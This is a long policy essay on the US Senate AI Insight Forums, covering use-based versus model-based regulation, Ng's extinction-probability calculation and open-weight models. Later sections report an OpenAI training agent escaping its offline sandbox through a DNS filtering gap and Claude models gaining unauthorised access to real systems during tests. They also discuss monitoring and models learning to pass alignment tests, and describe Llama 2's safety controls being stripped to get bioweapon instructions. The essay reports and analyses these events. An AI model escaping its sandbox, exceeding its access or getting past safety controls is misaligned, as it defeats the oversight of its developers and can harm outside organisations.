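Haven also objected to the December forum's agenda, which listed "alignment" as a subject. She argued that making a system do what its developer intends does not make the intention just. A system could be perfectly aligned with a government's malign purpose, or with a company's wish to profit at society's expense, and better engineering would not help.

Bengio also feared what people might do with a system that obeyed them, but he wanted public-interest laboratories and limits on who could release powerful models. Haven wanted ordinary people to have a say in what AI was for. She asked Congress to require developers to consult affected communities from a system's design until its retirement, even if this sometimes meant putting public wishes above commercial interests. She argued that humanity had no single "best outcome" to align a system with.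 That is a good reason to consult people, but it also means they will often disagree, and she did not explain who would choose between their answers.

Woodrow Hartzog, a Boston University law professor, had made a similar point about bias in September. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Hartzog, 2023), he argued that accurate systems are "if anything, more dangerous" because they are more attractive to powerful people who might abuse them. A facial recognition system that identified everyone equally well would prevent some false arrests but also make everyone easier to watch.

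Hartzog therefore called reducing bias a "half-measure" that was necessary but could persuade lawmakers they had done enough. He said the same of transparency, since people may know that an algorithm is judging them but be unable to do anything about it. He argued that companies' ethical principles were of little use if nobody could enforce them. He thought giving people control over their data was no better, because companies could design their products so that users kept clicking "I agree".

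### The laws they wanted

Many of these proposals drew on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. Alondra Nelson, then a senior White House science official, led the work, and Venkatasubramanian helped write it. Its five principles are that automated systems should be safe and effective, not discriminate, protect people's data, come with notice and an explanation, and offer a human alternative where appropriate. The Blueprint was nonbinding guidance, so Venkatasubramanian asked Congress to turn its ideas into legislation covering private companies as well as government.

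Givens (2023), in *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, wanted Congress to require audits and impact assessments. In an impact assessment, a company works out whom its system could harm and how it will prevent that harm, and an audit checks how the system performs. She wanted companies to repeat these checks wherever customers used the system, and did not want them simply to certify themselves against vague standards.

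Givens also argued that such rules would not hold back innovation. A small business buying hiring software had no good way to tell whether the software discriminated, but might be sued if it did. Nelson (2023) added in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* that regulation could encourage invention, as the Clean Air Act had done by spreading the use of catalytic converters in cars.

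Hewitt asked for a ban on discrimination that explicitly covered algorithms, and for developers and deployers to be liable if their products were not safe and effective. Narayanan wanted public lists of the automated systems that make decisions about people, and wanted those people to have a right to an explanation and a way to contest the result. He suggested minimum performance standards for the most serious decisions. Hartzog wanted to prohibit some practices, including emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and fully automated hiring and firing. He also proposed a legal duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from using AI to benefit themselves against the interests of the people who depended on them. Unions supported many of these protections and added demands about jobs and bargaining.

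These advocates disagreed on several details. Hewitt wanted developers to train AI only on the data of people who had consented, but Hartzog thought consent gave people little protection. Venkatasubramanian stressed how hard it was to understand AI systems, whereas Narayanan called the unexplainable "black box" a myth, because many predictive tools use simple statistics. Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist, told Miller that the government should ban black-box models from high-stakes decisions wherever an understandable model was just as accurate.

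Venkatasubramanian and Givens also differed over catastrophic risk. Venkatasubramanian dismissed the idea that AI would soon cause humanity's downfall, while Givens listed the biological and national security risks of frontier models among the subjects for legislation, alongside fraud using fabricated audio and video. Cummings (2023), in *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, wanted auditors to consider the psychological harm that biased systems do to people and communities, which most of the other proposals left out.

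The widest disagreement was over how much of the existing legal system to keep. Narayanan thought current agencies could carry out all his recommendations, because regulators in fields such as health and banking already knew their industries. Hartzog was open to creating a new federal agency and requiring companies to get licences before entering the market. He also rejected the common argument that the law should regulate only how people use a technology. Designers, he argued, build values into a technology before anyone uses it.

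## The case for regulating uses, not models

The argument for regulating uses instead of models, which Hartzog rejected, had wide support in business and at two Washington think tanks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) and the Cato Institute. Under this approach, most legal duties would begin when a hospital, a bank or a police force started using a model. The licensing plan that Altman suggested to the Senate, by contrast, might require OpenAI to get permission before releasing a powerful model, whatever its customers meant to do with it.

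### Ng's electric motor

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI companies through his firm AI Fund, argued for regulating uses rather than models at the December forum on long-term risk. He described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with too many uses to list. Few people at the forums would have disputed that. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, called AI "the ultimate dual-use technology", meaning it can do both good and harm. Participants disagreed about what AI's range of uses implied for the law.

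Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, used the alternating-current motor to distinguish a technology from its applications, such as a blender or an electric car. Motors do so many jobs that a regulator cannot tell what to guard against by looking at the motor alone, but can work out the benefits and dangers of a blender or a car and write rules to suit.

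Ng divided AI in the same way. Engineers train software on data and may test it in a company's data centre. At that stage he considered it a technology, "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application when engineers build it into something with a purpose, such as software for diagnosing disease. Ng wanted rules for applications, so that medical devices and self-driving cars would be safe and lending software would be fair.

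Ng objected mainly to compute thresholds, which regulate a model if its training used more than a set amount of computation. The White House had recently used this measure in an executive order. He compared it to regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower car motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower blender motor, but either could run a dangerous medical device, machinery in a bioweapons laboratory or an armed drone. Likewise, small and large models can both give bad medical advice, generate disinformation or control a weapon.

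The evidence on present harms supports him on this point. The health-care software that underestimated Black patients' needs and the Michigan system that wrongly accused people of fraud were not frontier models, so a law that applied only to the largest models would not have covered either.

### Duties that grow with risk and reach

Ng proposed regulating applications in tiers, as in workplace safety, where large employers face stricter requirements than small ones. An application's tier would depend partly on the harm it could cause, which could range from a chatbot spreading false information to a medical device killing someone.

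Ng also wanted requirements to increase with the number of people who use an application, because a company whose chatbot has 100 million users creates far more risk than a research project testing one on 100 people. He added that organisations with many users can usually afford to comply, whereas the same rules might put a start-up out of business.

Ng also wanted compulsory transparency for the largest platforms. The public had learned about many of social media's problems through whistleblowers, journalists, academics and luck. Ng said even YouTube's own employees were not broadly aware that its years of tuning recommendations to keep people watching had amplified hateful content. He suspected that AI products had similar hidden problems, such as a boyfriend or girlfriend chatbot that might manipulate a user's feelings for profit. He wanted government agencies, academics and journalists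 to be able to obtain information from any company that delivers content to a large audience, while protecting users' privacy.

Reach, like horsepower, is a rough measure of risk. It works well for disinformation, which does more damage as its audience grows, but a court or benefits office can ruin people's lives with software that has few users. Ng's tiers would protect those people only if regulators gave enough weight to how serious the decision is.

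### IBM's precision regulation

Christina Montgomery had made a similar argument for IBM in May. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) pointed out that people can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane, but the rules for desks and aeroplanes do not depend mainly on the wrench. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, she told senators to regulate AI "at the point of risk", which she defined as the point where technology meets society.

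Her plan had four parts:

- The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would face lighter rules than a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job.
- The government would define which uses were high-risk, so that companies knew in advance what the law required of them.
- Consumers would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system.
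- Companies would assess the impact of high-risk systems, including any bias, and attest that they had done so. For some systems, such as those the police use, deployers would have to keep monitoring and retesting them.

Much of this, including the impact assessments, resembled what Givens and other advocates wanted. The main difference was over enforcement. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) asked for federal law to preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. She wanted expert agencies to enforce the rules and did not want Congress to give individuals a right to sue under them.

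IBM did not hold strictly to its own principle. Montgomery wanted to make developers disclose technical information about how they had built a model, how it performed and what data they had trained it on. That rule would apply to the model regardless of its use. It would also address a practical problem with use-based regulation, since deployers often cannot see inside the software they buy and can hardly meet their duties without information from the developer.

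### Why existing law might be enough

Montgomery wanted new rules for risky uses, but others doubted that Congress needed many. Huddleston told the elections forum that existing law does not "get tossed out the window" when someone breaks it with AI (*Statement of Jennifer Huddleston*, 2023). She wanted lawmakers to ask, before writing a new rule, whether the law already addresses the harm and where the harm occurs, since it often comes from a person's actions and not from the technology.

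William Dally of Nvidia gave examples of existing rules that apply to AI. A medical chatbot has to comply with the Food and Drug Administration's rules, employers may not discriminate whether or not they use software, and lending law makes no exception for AI (Dally, 2023, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*).

ITIF's *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023) gave general advice based on this approach, including "Regulate sectors, not technologies" and "Regulate performance, not process". ITIF worried that badly written rules would delay uses of AI that save lives or raise living standards. It also thought that anything legal for a person to do should be legal for AI, according to RTInsights' *Center for Data Innovation Outlines 10 Principles for AI Regulation*.

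That last principle overlooks scale. A police officer may recognise a face in a crowd, but facial recognition software can search for the same face among millions. The law may reasonably treat these differently, even if each comparison is the same.

Blumenthal disagreed with colleagues who thought the country already had enough laws. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he told the September hearing that the country had general rules against unfair and deceptive competition, but nobody concluded from this that medical devices and cars needed no safety rules of their own. Existing law can also act too late, as it did in Hewitt's robocall case.

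### The argument from competition with China

Opponents of heavy regulation also warned that it would help China. Martin Casado, a partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, argued at the December forum that a country that falls behind in AI will also fall behind in cybersecurity, intelligence and warfare (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). He said its economy would gain less from the technology and it would lose influence over the standards that other countries adopt. He thought the United States was ahead because its companies had been free to experiment, and that it would lose this advantage if it limited development.

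Senators took the rivalry seriously. At the national security forum that day, Schumer referred to China, its government or its investors eight times in his opening remarks of about 450 words, by Miller's count.

However, the argument does not by itself favour rules for uses over rules for models. Strict rules for hospitals and lenders could slow the spread of AI through the economy, which Casado wanted to protect. Altman also told senators that regulation might slow American companies and let China get ahead, but he still wanted licences. He wanted the regulatory burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, and not on smaller firms.

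Dally instead concluded from foreign competition that safety rules would work only if every major power took part. He argued that researchers publish their algorithms, software crosses borders at the press of a button, and no country controls a "chokepoint" in AI development. Altman was more hopeful about what the United States could do alone. He told the May hearing that few companies made competitive chips and that American power over them could help the country set international standards. Bourgon's plan for a coalition also depended on controlling chips. Dally's employer, Nvidia, sold those chips, so it had a commercial reason to dispute that they were a chokepoint.

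### Where a model differs from a motor

A chatbot's user can give it a new purpose by typing a sentence. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, raised this with Montgomery in May. The same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud, and Hirono did not see how a law based on uses would distinguish between them. She ran out of time before Montgomery could reply. Earlier in the hearing, Montgomery had suggested that anyone using an algorithm in elections should disclose its data and performance, but a fraudster would not comply.

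Ng's plan partly addresses this problem, because a chatbot with 100 million users is already an application and its developer would face the heaviest transparency duties. But the number of users is a poor measure of the risk of the most serious misuse, since a biological attack might need only one user.

People also find uses that developers did not plan. Gary Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, a program that outsiders built soon after OpenAI released plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services. Auto-GPT gave AI systems direct internet access and let them write source code. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, told IBM's Montgomery that nobody knew all the highest-risk uses yet. IBM answered that regulators should keep looking for gaps in their powers, and that rules based on risk would cover new applications as they appeared.

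Dally thought the danger from a model was limited by what people connected it to. A system trained to answer questions cannot drive a car or run the power grid, even if it can explain how, because nobody has connected it to either. He thought people would always decide how much power to give it. "At its core, AI is a software program, not a nuclear reactor," he wrote. Auto-GPT weakens this argument because it shows how quickly people will connect a model to other systems.

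Dally made an exception for frontier models, by which he meant a coming generation far larger than ChatGPT. He said they might have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities", so he did not want developers to release them until they were safe. This is a substantial concession, because a model's hidden abilities carry over into every product built on it, and the developer is usually in the best position to look for them. Casado claimed that recent advances had solved the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions. If that were true, hidden abilities would be less worrying, but he named no method, and Bourgon told the same forum the opposite.

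Some dangers could arise before there is any application to regulate. The deception and self-copying that Bengio feared could happen while a developer was still testing a system. An employee might also misuse it, or a thief might steal its weights. A system in a data centre with no end users is a technology rather than an application by Ng's definition, so his tiers would not cover it.

Altman was more open to rules at this stage. He told Hawley that OpenAI had no reason to think training its next model would itself be dangerous, but added, "that may happen." He wanted developers to test, before deploying a model, whether it could copy itself and escape. He also told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that the law should limit both what a deployed model can do and what it actually does.

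Altman's proposal also avoids much of Ng's objection to regulating models by size. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but he would prefer to base the decision on what a model can do, such as whether it could help create new biological agents. Testing for an ability like that measures a particular danger much more directly than size does.

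Ng, who saw no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction, replied that people should study such dangers before regulating for them. He wanted agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to list the steps that would lead to a disaster and estimate how likely each was. Lawmakers could then block a step without restricting the whole technology. He compared a chatbot's advice on making a bioweapon to its advice on winning an Olympic medal, which may be sensible but leaves nearly all the work to do. The later trial by Hong and colleagues fits this view, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

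He also expected a warning, because well-funded drug companies would probably use AI to create many cheap cures before terrorists could use it to create a weapon. But the warning might come too late, because cures, unlike weapons, have to be safe as well as effective.

This answer works better for bioweapons than for a system that escapes during testing. Someone making a bioweapon still needs materials and a laboratory, which the law can control, but the developer may be the only one able to stop a system from escaping. Ng expected other leading AI systems to detect and report a rogue one. IBM came closer to proposing a rule for the testing stage. It wanted companies that develop AI to have strong internal controls, including an ethics board, and was willing to have the law require them.

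### How much regulation they would accept

Andreessen was the most hostile to regulation. A week before he attended the October forum on innovation, he published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" attacking efforts to regulate technology, as Axios reported in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). He argued that AI might save lives, so pausing its development could lead to deaths.

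Huddleston would accept narrow rules for specific harms that existing law did not address, or for applications almost certain to be catastrophic or irreversible, but otherwise preferred voluntary standards. She disagreed with Ng and Montgomery about compulsory transparency. In a separate statement for the record, she warned that a general duty to disclose AI would cover search engines, spellcheckers and voice assistants, and that people would stop noticing the labels. This is a good objection to labelling everything, but it does not apply to Ng's plan to let researchers examine the largest platforms.

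Dally went further than Huddleston. He noted that people already need licences to fly, practise medicine or run a bank, and wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements as well". In his spoken testimony, he said only that they "could be" subject to such requirements "when necessary".

Montgomery accepted the most regulation of the five. She cited the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses outright, as a good example of regulating by use. She struggled when Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked her for yes-or-no answers. She did not think AI needed a new agency, but when he asked whether companies should need a licence to produce tools like ChatGPT, she said, "some of them, potentially, yes". Later in the hearing she told Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine the need for a specialised agency. Montgomery (2023) returned to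 IBM's original position in a later opinion article for The Hill, urging Congress to invest in existing agencies and "not create something new from scratch".

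## Which harms should the law address first?

Congress could regulate both models and their uses, but it had limited time, and participants disagreed about which harms it should address first. They often treated this as a single dispute, although it combined three independent questions: how likely an AI catastrophe is, whether talking about one distracts from present harms, and whether the two kinds of harm need different laws.

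### The p(doom) question

At the December forum on long-term risk, Schumer asked each participant for their p(doom) and their "p(hope)" for AGI, Miller reported. One participant called the exercise "kind of surreal" and said the answers varied widely, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*. Some people declined to answer.

Malo Bourgon gave a p(doom) in the double digits but told Miller that he saw little use in an exact figure. He considered the odds unacceptably high whether they were 50%, 25% or about 17%. If he was right about the rough size of the risk, Congress did not need a more precise number before acting.

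Stuart Russell rejected the question of how likely disaster is. "It's a decision problem," he told Miller, because people are choosing what will happen, not just forecasting it like the weather. The chance of disaster depends on what governments and developers do, so a single number combines a judgement about technology with a guess about politics. But legislators still need estimates to make that decision, because choosing between two rules requires knowing roughly how much each would reduce the risk.

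In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar, 2023), ITIF analyst Hodan Omaar gave no number for the chance of an AGI disaster, but put it close to that of other hypothetical, unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. When CERN, the European laboratory, was preparing its Large Hadron Collider, people feared that it might produce a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The fear was so persistent that CERN still addresses it on its website. The collider has run since 2008 without creating any such black hole, and Omaar thought it would have been misguided to halt the research.

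Omaar's collider example is a good reason to be wary of frightening predictions, but it is little help in judging the size of the risk from AI. Physicists could use well-tested theory to work out what a collider would do, while research on AI safety was, as Omaar agreed, still at an early stage.

She did not want Congress to ignore the danger, so she proposed an institute modelled on SETI, which searches for signs of extraterrestrial life. Its staff would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it and plan whom to alert if anyone built it. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could send in reports. The institute would raise the alarm only after someone had built AGI, which Bengio feared might be too late.

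Senator Young told reporters that there were many gradations between "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", and that he wanted a method for measuring them, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*.

### Ng's one in ten million

Ng had presented such a method at the same forum. He distrusted averages of expert opinion because people tend to overestimate dangers they can easily picture. He proposed instead to multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a particular catastrophe.

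In his example, someone asks an AI system to reduce carbon emissions, and it decides that the best way is to wipe out humanity. The table shows his estimates beside a second set invented for illustration.

| Step, over the next 100 years | Ng's estimate | Illustrative alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 0.1% | 10% |
| Other leading AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it | 1% | 50% |
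| The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for example with nuclear weapons | 1% | 10% |
| **All three steps happen** | **1 in 10 million** | **0.5%, or 1 in 200** |

Ng calculated 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 and said that at this rate, AI would cause human extinction about once in a billion years. The alternative calculation, 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.005, gives a result 50,000 times higher. Both use the same method, so the disagreement is about the inputs.

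Ng gave a reason for each of his points. He said that current systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, that companies, academics and others are getting better at identifying AI risks, and that nuclear weapons and similar tools have strong safeguards.

Ng based the 0.1% on the systems of 2023, but the estimate has to cover a century. If developers trained ten leading systems a year, that would make 1,000 systems, and his figure would imply that each had only about a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue in this way. That may be true, but the good behaviour of a few early chatbots doesn't establish it. His second figure also assumes that people keep working on safety, so it depends partly on the kind of policy that senators were debating.

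Multiplying also gives the right answer only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose one system goes rogue because of a flaw in a training method that every developer uses. The other leading systems may share the flaw, which would make them much less likely to raise the alarm. If the chance that they fail to raise it rose from 1% to 50%, Ng's total would rise to 1 in 200,000, even with his other two figures unchanged. Similarly, a system that had avoided detection would probably be unusually capable, and so more likely than most to get past the safeguards on weapons.

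The calculation also covers only one way AI could cause a disaster. It leaves out others, such as a person deliberately using AI to kill and the gradual loss of control that Bengio described. Omaar's statement included a danger that requires neither a rogue system nor a malicious user. AI might become good enough at locating a rival country's nuclear weapons to undermine that country's ability to retaliate, which could make nuclear war more likely.

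To estimate the total risk, someone would have to do a similar calculation for each route and combine the results. Nine more routes as unlikely as Ng's would raise the total only to about one in a million. But a single overlooked route with a 0.1% chance would be 10,000 times as likely as his.

Okezue Bell, president of the group Fidutam, told Miller that participants argued over whether AGI should be the main doomsday scenario. Bell's group feared that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into much larger dangers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had made the related argument that existing kinds of AI could worsen threats to humanity from other sources. On this view, a law against present harms might also prevent some catastrophes.

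Ng called his figures hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable, including the assumption that the rogue AI would be one of the world's top systems. He presented the calculation as an example of how to estimate a risk and wanted agencies to make such estimates more rigorously. The calculation is most useful for showing exactly where people disagree. Bourgon, for example, would have to say which of Ng's figures he considered too low, or which scenario Ng had missed.

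### What the 2026 evidence adds

In December 2025 people could still argue that no evidence supported any part of such a scenario. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) did so, saying that after 60 years nobody had seen AI systems strategically working against people or repeatedly improving themselves. It concluded that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. Several events in 2026 gave researchers something more concrete to examine.

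On 20 September, an AI agent that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot on the internet by exploiting a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, the internet's address directory. The agent was supposed to practise searching an offline copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case (its argument that the system was safe to run) had assumed that the model could not access the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October.

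The agent had first used its built-in search tool, then tried and failed to reach a search engine directly, according to the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Daily's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). This suggests that it was still trying to complete its task, by a route OpenAI had tried to block. The agent resembles Bengio's contractor, who follows the wording of a contract but defeats its purpose. OpenAI's training already penalised this kind of escape, but not enough to prevent it. Nothing suggests, however, that the agent wanted to harm anyone, which the first step of Ng's scenario requires.

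OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. This supports Ng's expectation that someone would notice a system misbehaving.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One case dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

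These cases are poor evidence of a harmful goal, since the models had good reason to believe that their targets were not real. They are more useful as evidence about detection. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had picked out, so AI did help to find AI's misbehaviour, as Ng had hoped. However, a model that reviews the work of closely related models may share their faults, which could make Ng's second step more likely than he thought.

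Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gave the fullest estimate of the overall danger. Much as Ng had recommended, it breaks the danger into separate claims and judges each one, though in words instead of percentages. Anthropic thought it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, widespread misalignment that it had not discovered. If they did, it thought it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe. Ng was much more confident at the equivalent stage, at 99%, but he was estimating the risk of extinction and not of every catastrophe. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

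In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at the evaluation group METR, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

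The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it but did neither. In the Senate dispute, the sceptics can point out that independent reviewers considered the current danger low, and Bengio's side can answer that this reassurance depends on the models' limited ability and won't hold as they improve.

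That could happen quickly if AI begins to do much of the research needed to build better AI. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November and drew on much more private data. METR agreed the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automating such research.

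More incidents would not settle how likely a catastrophe is. The researcher Ajeya Cotra warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to pass them. In a more convincing experiment, one team would secretly train harmful goals into models and another would try to find them. Ng's low figures would be easier to defend if the second team succeeded reliably as models became more capable, while frequent failures would support Bengio.

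### Does catastrophe distract from present harms?

Ng and Haven disagreed about much else, but both worried that discussion of catastrophe would distract Congress. Ng thought leaders in Congress and the White House had limited time for AI, and that sensational fears might keep them from dealing with actually risky products. He also said some students were avoiding the field because they did not want to contribute to human extinction. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* later disputed.

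The best direct test of the idea that talk of existential risk distracts from immediate harms involved ordinary people, not legislators. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. They randomly divided participants into groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

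The headlines about threats to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose by 0.18 points. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

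One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion when they tested campaign messages. They argued that warnings of extinction had not led to lasting public action, but that concern about AI rose when messages dealt with nearer problems such as jobs and mental health. If they are right, public indifference is a bigger threat to campaigners against catastrophic risk than being crowded out is to civil rights groups.

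However, it is easier for a person to worry about two things at once than for a committee to draft two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from months of news coverage and lobbying.

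There is little other evidence about institutions. Only one of Schumer's nine forums was devoted to long-term risk, which counts against the idea that catastrophic risk dominated the Senate's discussions. But the forum schedule does not show which bills senators later spent their time on.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raised another problem with one version of the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, drawing attention away from present harms. ChatGPT may instead have caused the investment, and the investment may have caused the worry about extinction. The paper gave more weight to the possibility that technology executives distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, which they could do whether or not anyone was talking about extinction.

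To settle the question, researchers would need records of how committees, agencies and funders divided their staff time and money before and after ChatGPT's release. They would also have to estimate how much would have been spent on addressing discrimination without competition from catastrophic risk. Spending on both could rise while discrimination still received less than it would have without that competition.

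### Where Haven's tests and Bengio's differ

Haven and Bengio both wanted the law to make developers test their systems, and neither trusted companies to judge the results alone. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) found similar agreement among researchers more generally. People worried about present harms and those worried about losing control of AI supported many of the same policies, including stronger regulation and assessments of a system's likely effects.

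The tests would be quite different, though. Bengio's would look for dangerous abilities and signs that a model might escape human control. The health-care software that underestimated Black patients' needs would have passed easily, because it had no such abilities and could not escape control. Haven's tests would look for harm to people's rights and opportunities. To find such harm in that software, researchers had to compare its scores with patients' later health, which they could not have done by questioning a model in a laboratory. An audit of a hospital's software would not have uncovered the gap in OpenAI's filters either.

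They also differed on what should happen when a system failed. Bengio put the burden of proof on the developer, while Haven wanted the people affected to have a say in a system's design and to be able to refuse the system. Patients can tell a hospital whether its software treats them fairly, but they have no special knowledge of whether a model can get around its safeguards.

The two approaches could conflict over how much to make public. Public reporting of test results, which Haven wanted, works well for a biased hiring tool. But a full account of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack could be dangerous, which is why Anthropic withheld details of its 2023 study. A law could require full disclosure to a regulator and partial disclosure to everyone else.

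The agent in OpenAI's September incident escaped during training, so a check just before release would have come too late. Preventing a similar escape would require rules for how developers run and monitor models internally. Such rules would not have helped Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested after a false facial recognition match.

Two sets of rules seem more practical than a single law, one for the few companies that train frontier models and another for the many organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. A single law would be enough if the same tests could catch known failures as varied as the health-care software, Michigan's false fraud accusations and OpenAI's escape, but the differences between these cases make that unlikely.

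Congress would still have to decide which rules to write first, and better evidence might not settle that. Bristow and colleagues found that the two groups of researchers also had different values. Researchers focused on losing control of AI tended to consider everyone who might be affected, including future generations, while those focused on present harms gave priority to people who already carry an unfair share of society's burdens.

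How much the probability matters therefore depends on how someone ranks harms. For a world of 8 billion people, Ng's estimate implies an average of 800 deaths over a century, while the illustrative 0.5% implies 40 million. For someone who ranks harms by expected deaths, that difference could decide which to address first. Someone who gives priority to people already suffering an injustice might start with the 40,000 whom Michigan's system may have wrongly accused, whichever number was right. At the end of the forum, Schumer avoided ranking the two. He called for guardrails against both short-term risks, such as bias, and long-term ones, and left the drafting to the committees.

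## Should powerful models be open to download?

Rules for frontier developers are easiest to enforce when only the developer has copies of its model. Meta gave up that control over its language model Llama 2 in July 2023, when it posted the model's weights for download. Its chief executive had to defend the decision two months later at the first Insight Forum.

### The argument over Llama 2

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of social media companies, said his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours' work. He said the altered model then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. Two people familiar with the private meeting described the exchange to the Washington Post, whose report the Press Herald reprinted.

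*Mark Zuckerberg confronted about Meta's Llama 2 AI* (Hays and Metzger, 2023) gave a fuller account, based partly on what two senators who were present said. The weapon was anthrax, and Zuckerberg said anyone could find a guide on YouTube. Harris answered that YouTube did not show such guides and that, even if it did, they would be less detailed than what Llama 2 offered. One senator remembered the exchange as one of the few moments that caught people's attention, because nearly everyone else had said the same thing about protecting innovation "with safeguards in place". Nobody pursued it, and the meeting moved on to the next speaker.

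Harris's claim about the safety controls was well supported. Bengio also told senators, in December, that removing them from Llama 2 took little effort and a few hundred dollars. It is much less clear that the instructions were any good, since neither account mentions anyone checking them. Amodei had told senators in July that AI could fill in some of the specialised steps in making a biological weapon, but only "incompletely and unreliably". The leading models of the time were considerably more capable than Llama 2.

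Zuckerberg's reply was also incomplete, because public information can still be hard to use. Someone has to find the pieces, tell good advice from bad and put it all in order. Harris was concerned about how much of that work the model would do.

Harris said in a statement that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'" Altman, whose company kept its best models closed, told reporters that some models were fine to open, but that some future ones might not be, and that people would need to evaluate them as they went.

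### What counts as open

The term "open source" comes from software whose code anyone may read and change, and it fits AI only loosely. In CDT's *Launch of NTIAs Public Consultation Process on Widely Available AI Foundation Model* (2024), a speaker put air quotes around the phrase and asked for more precise language.

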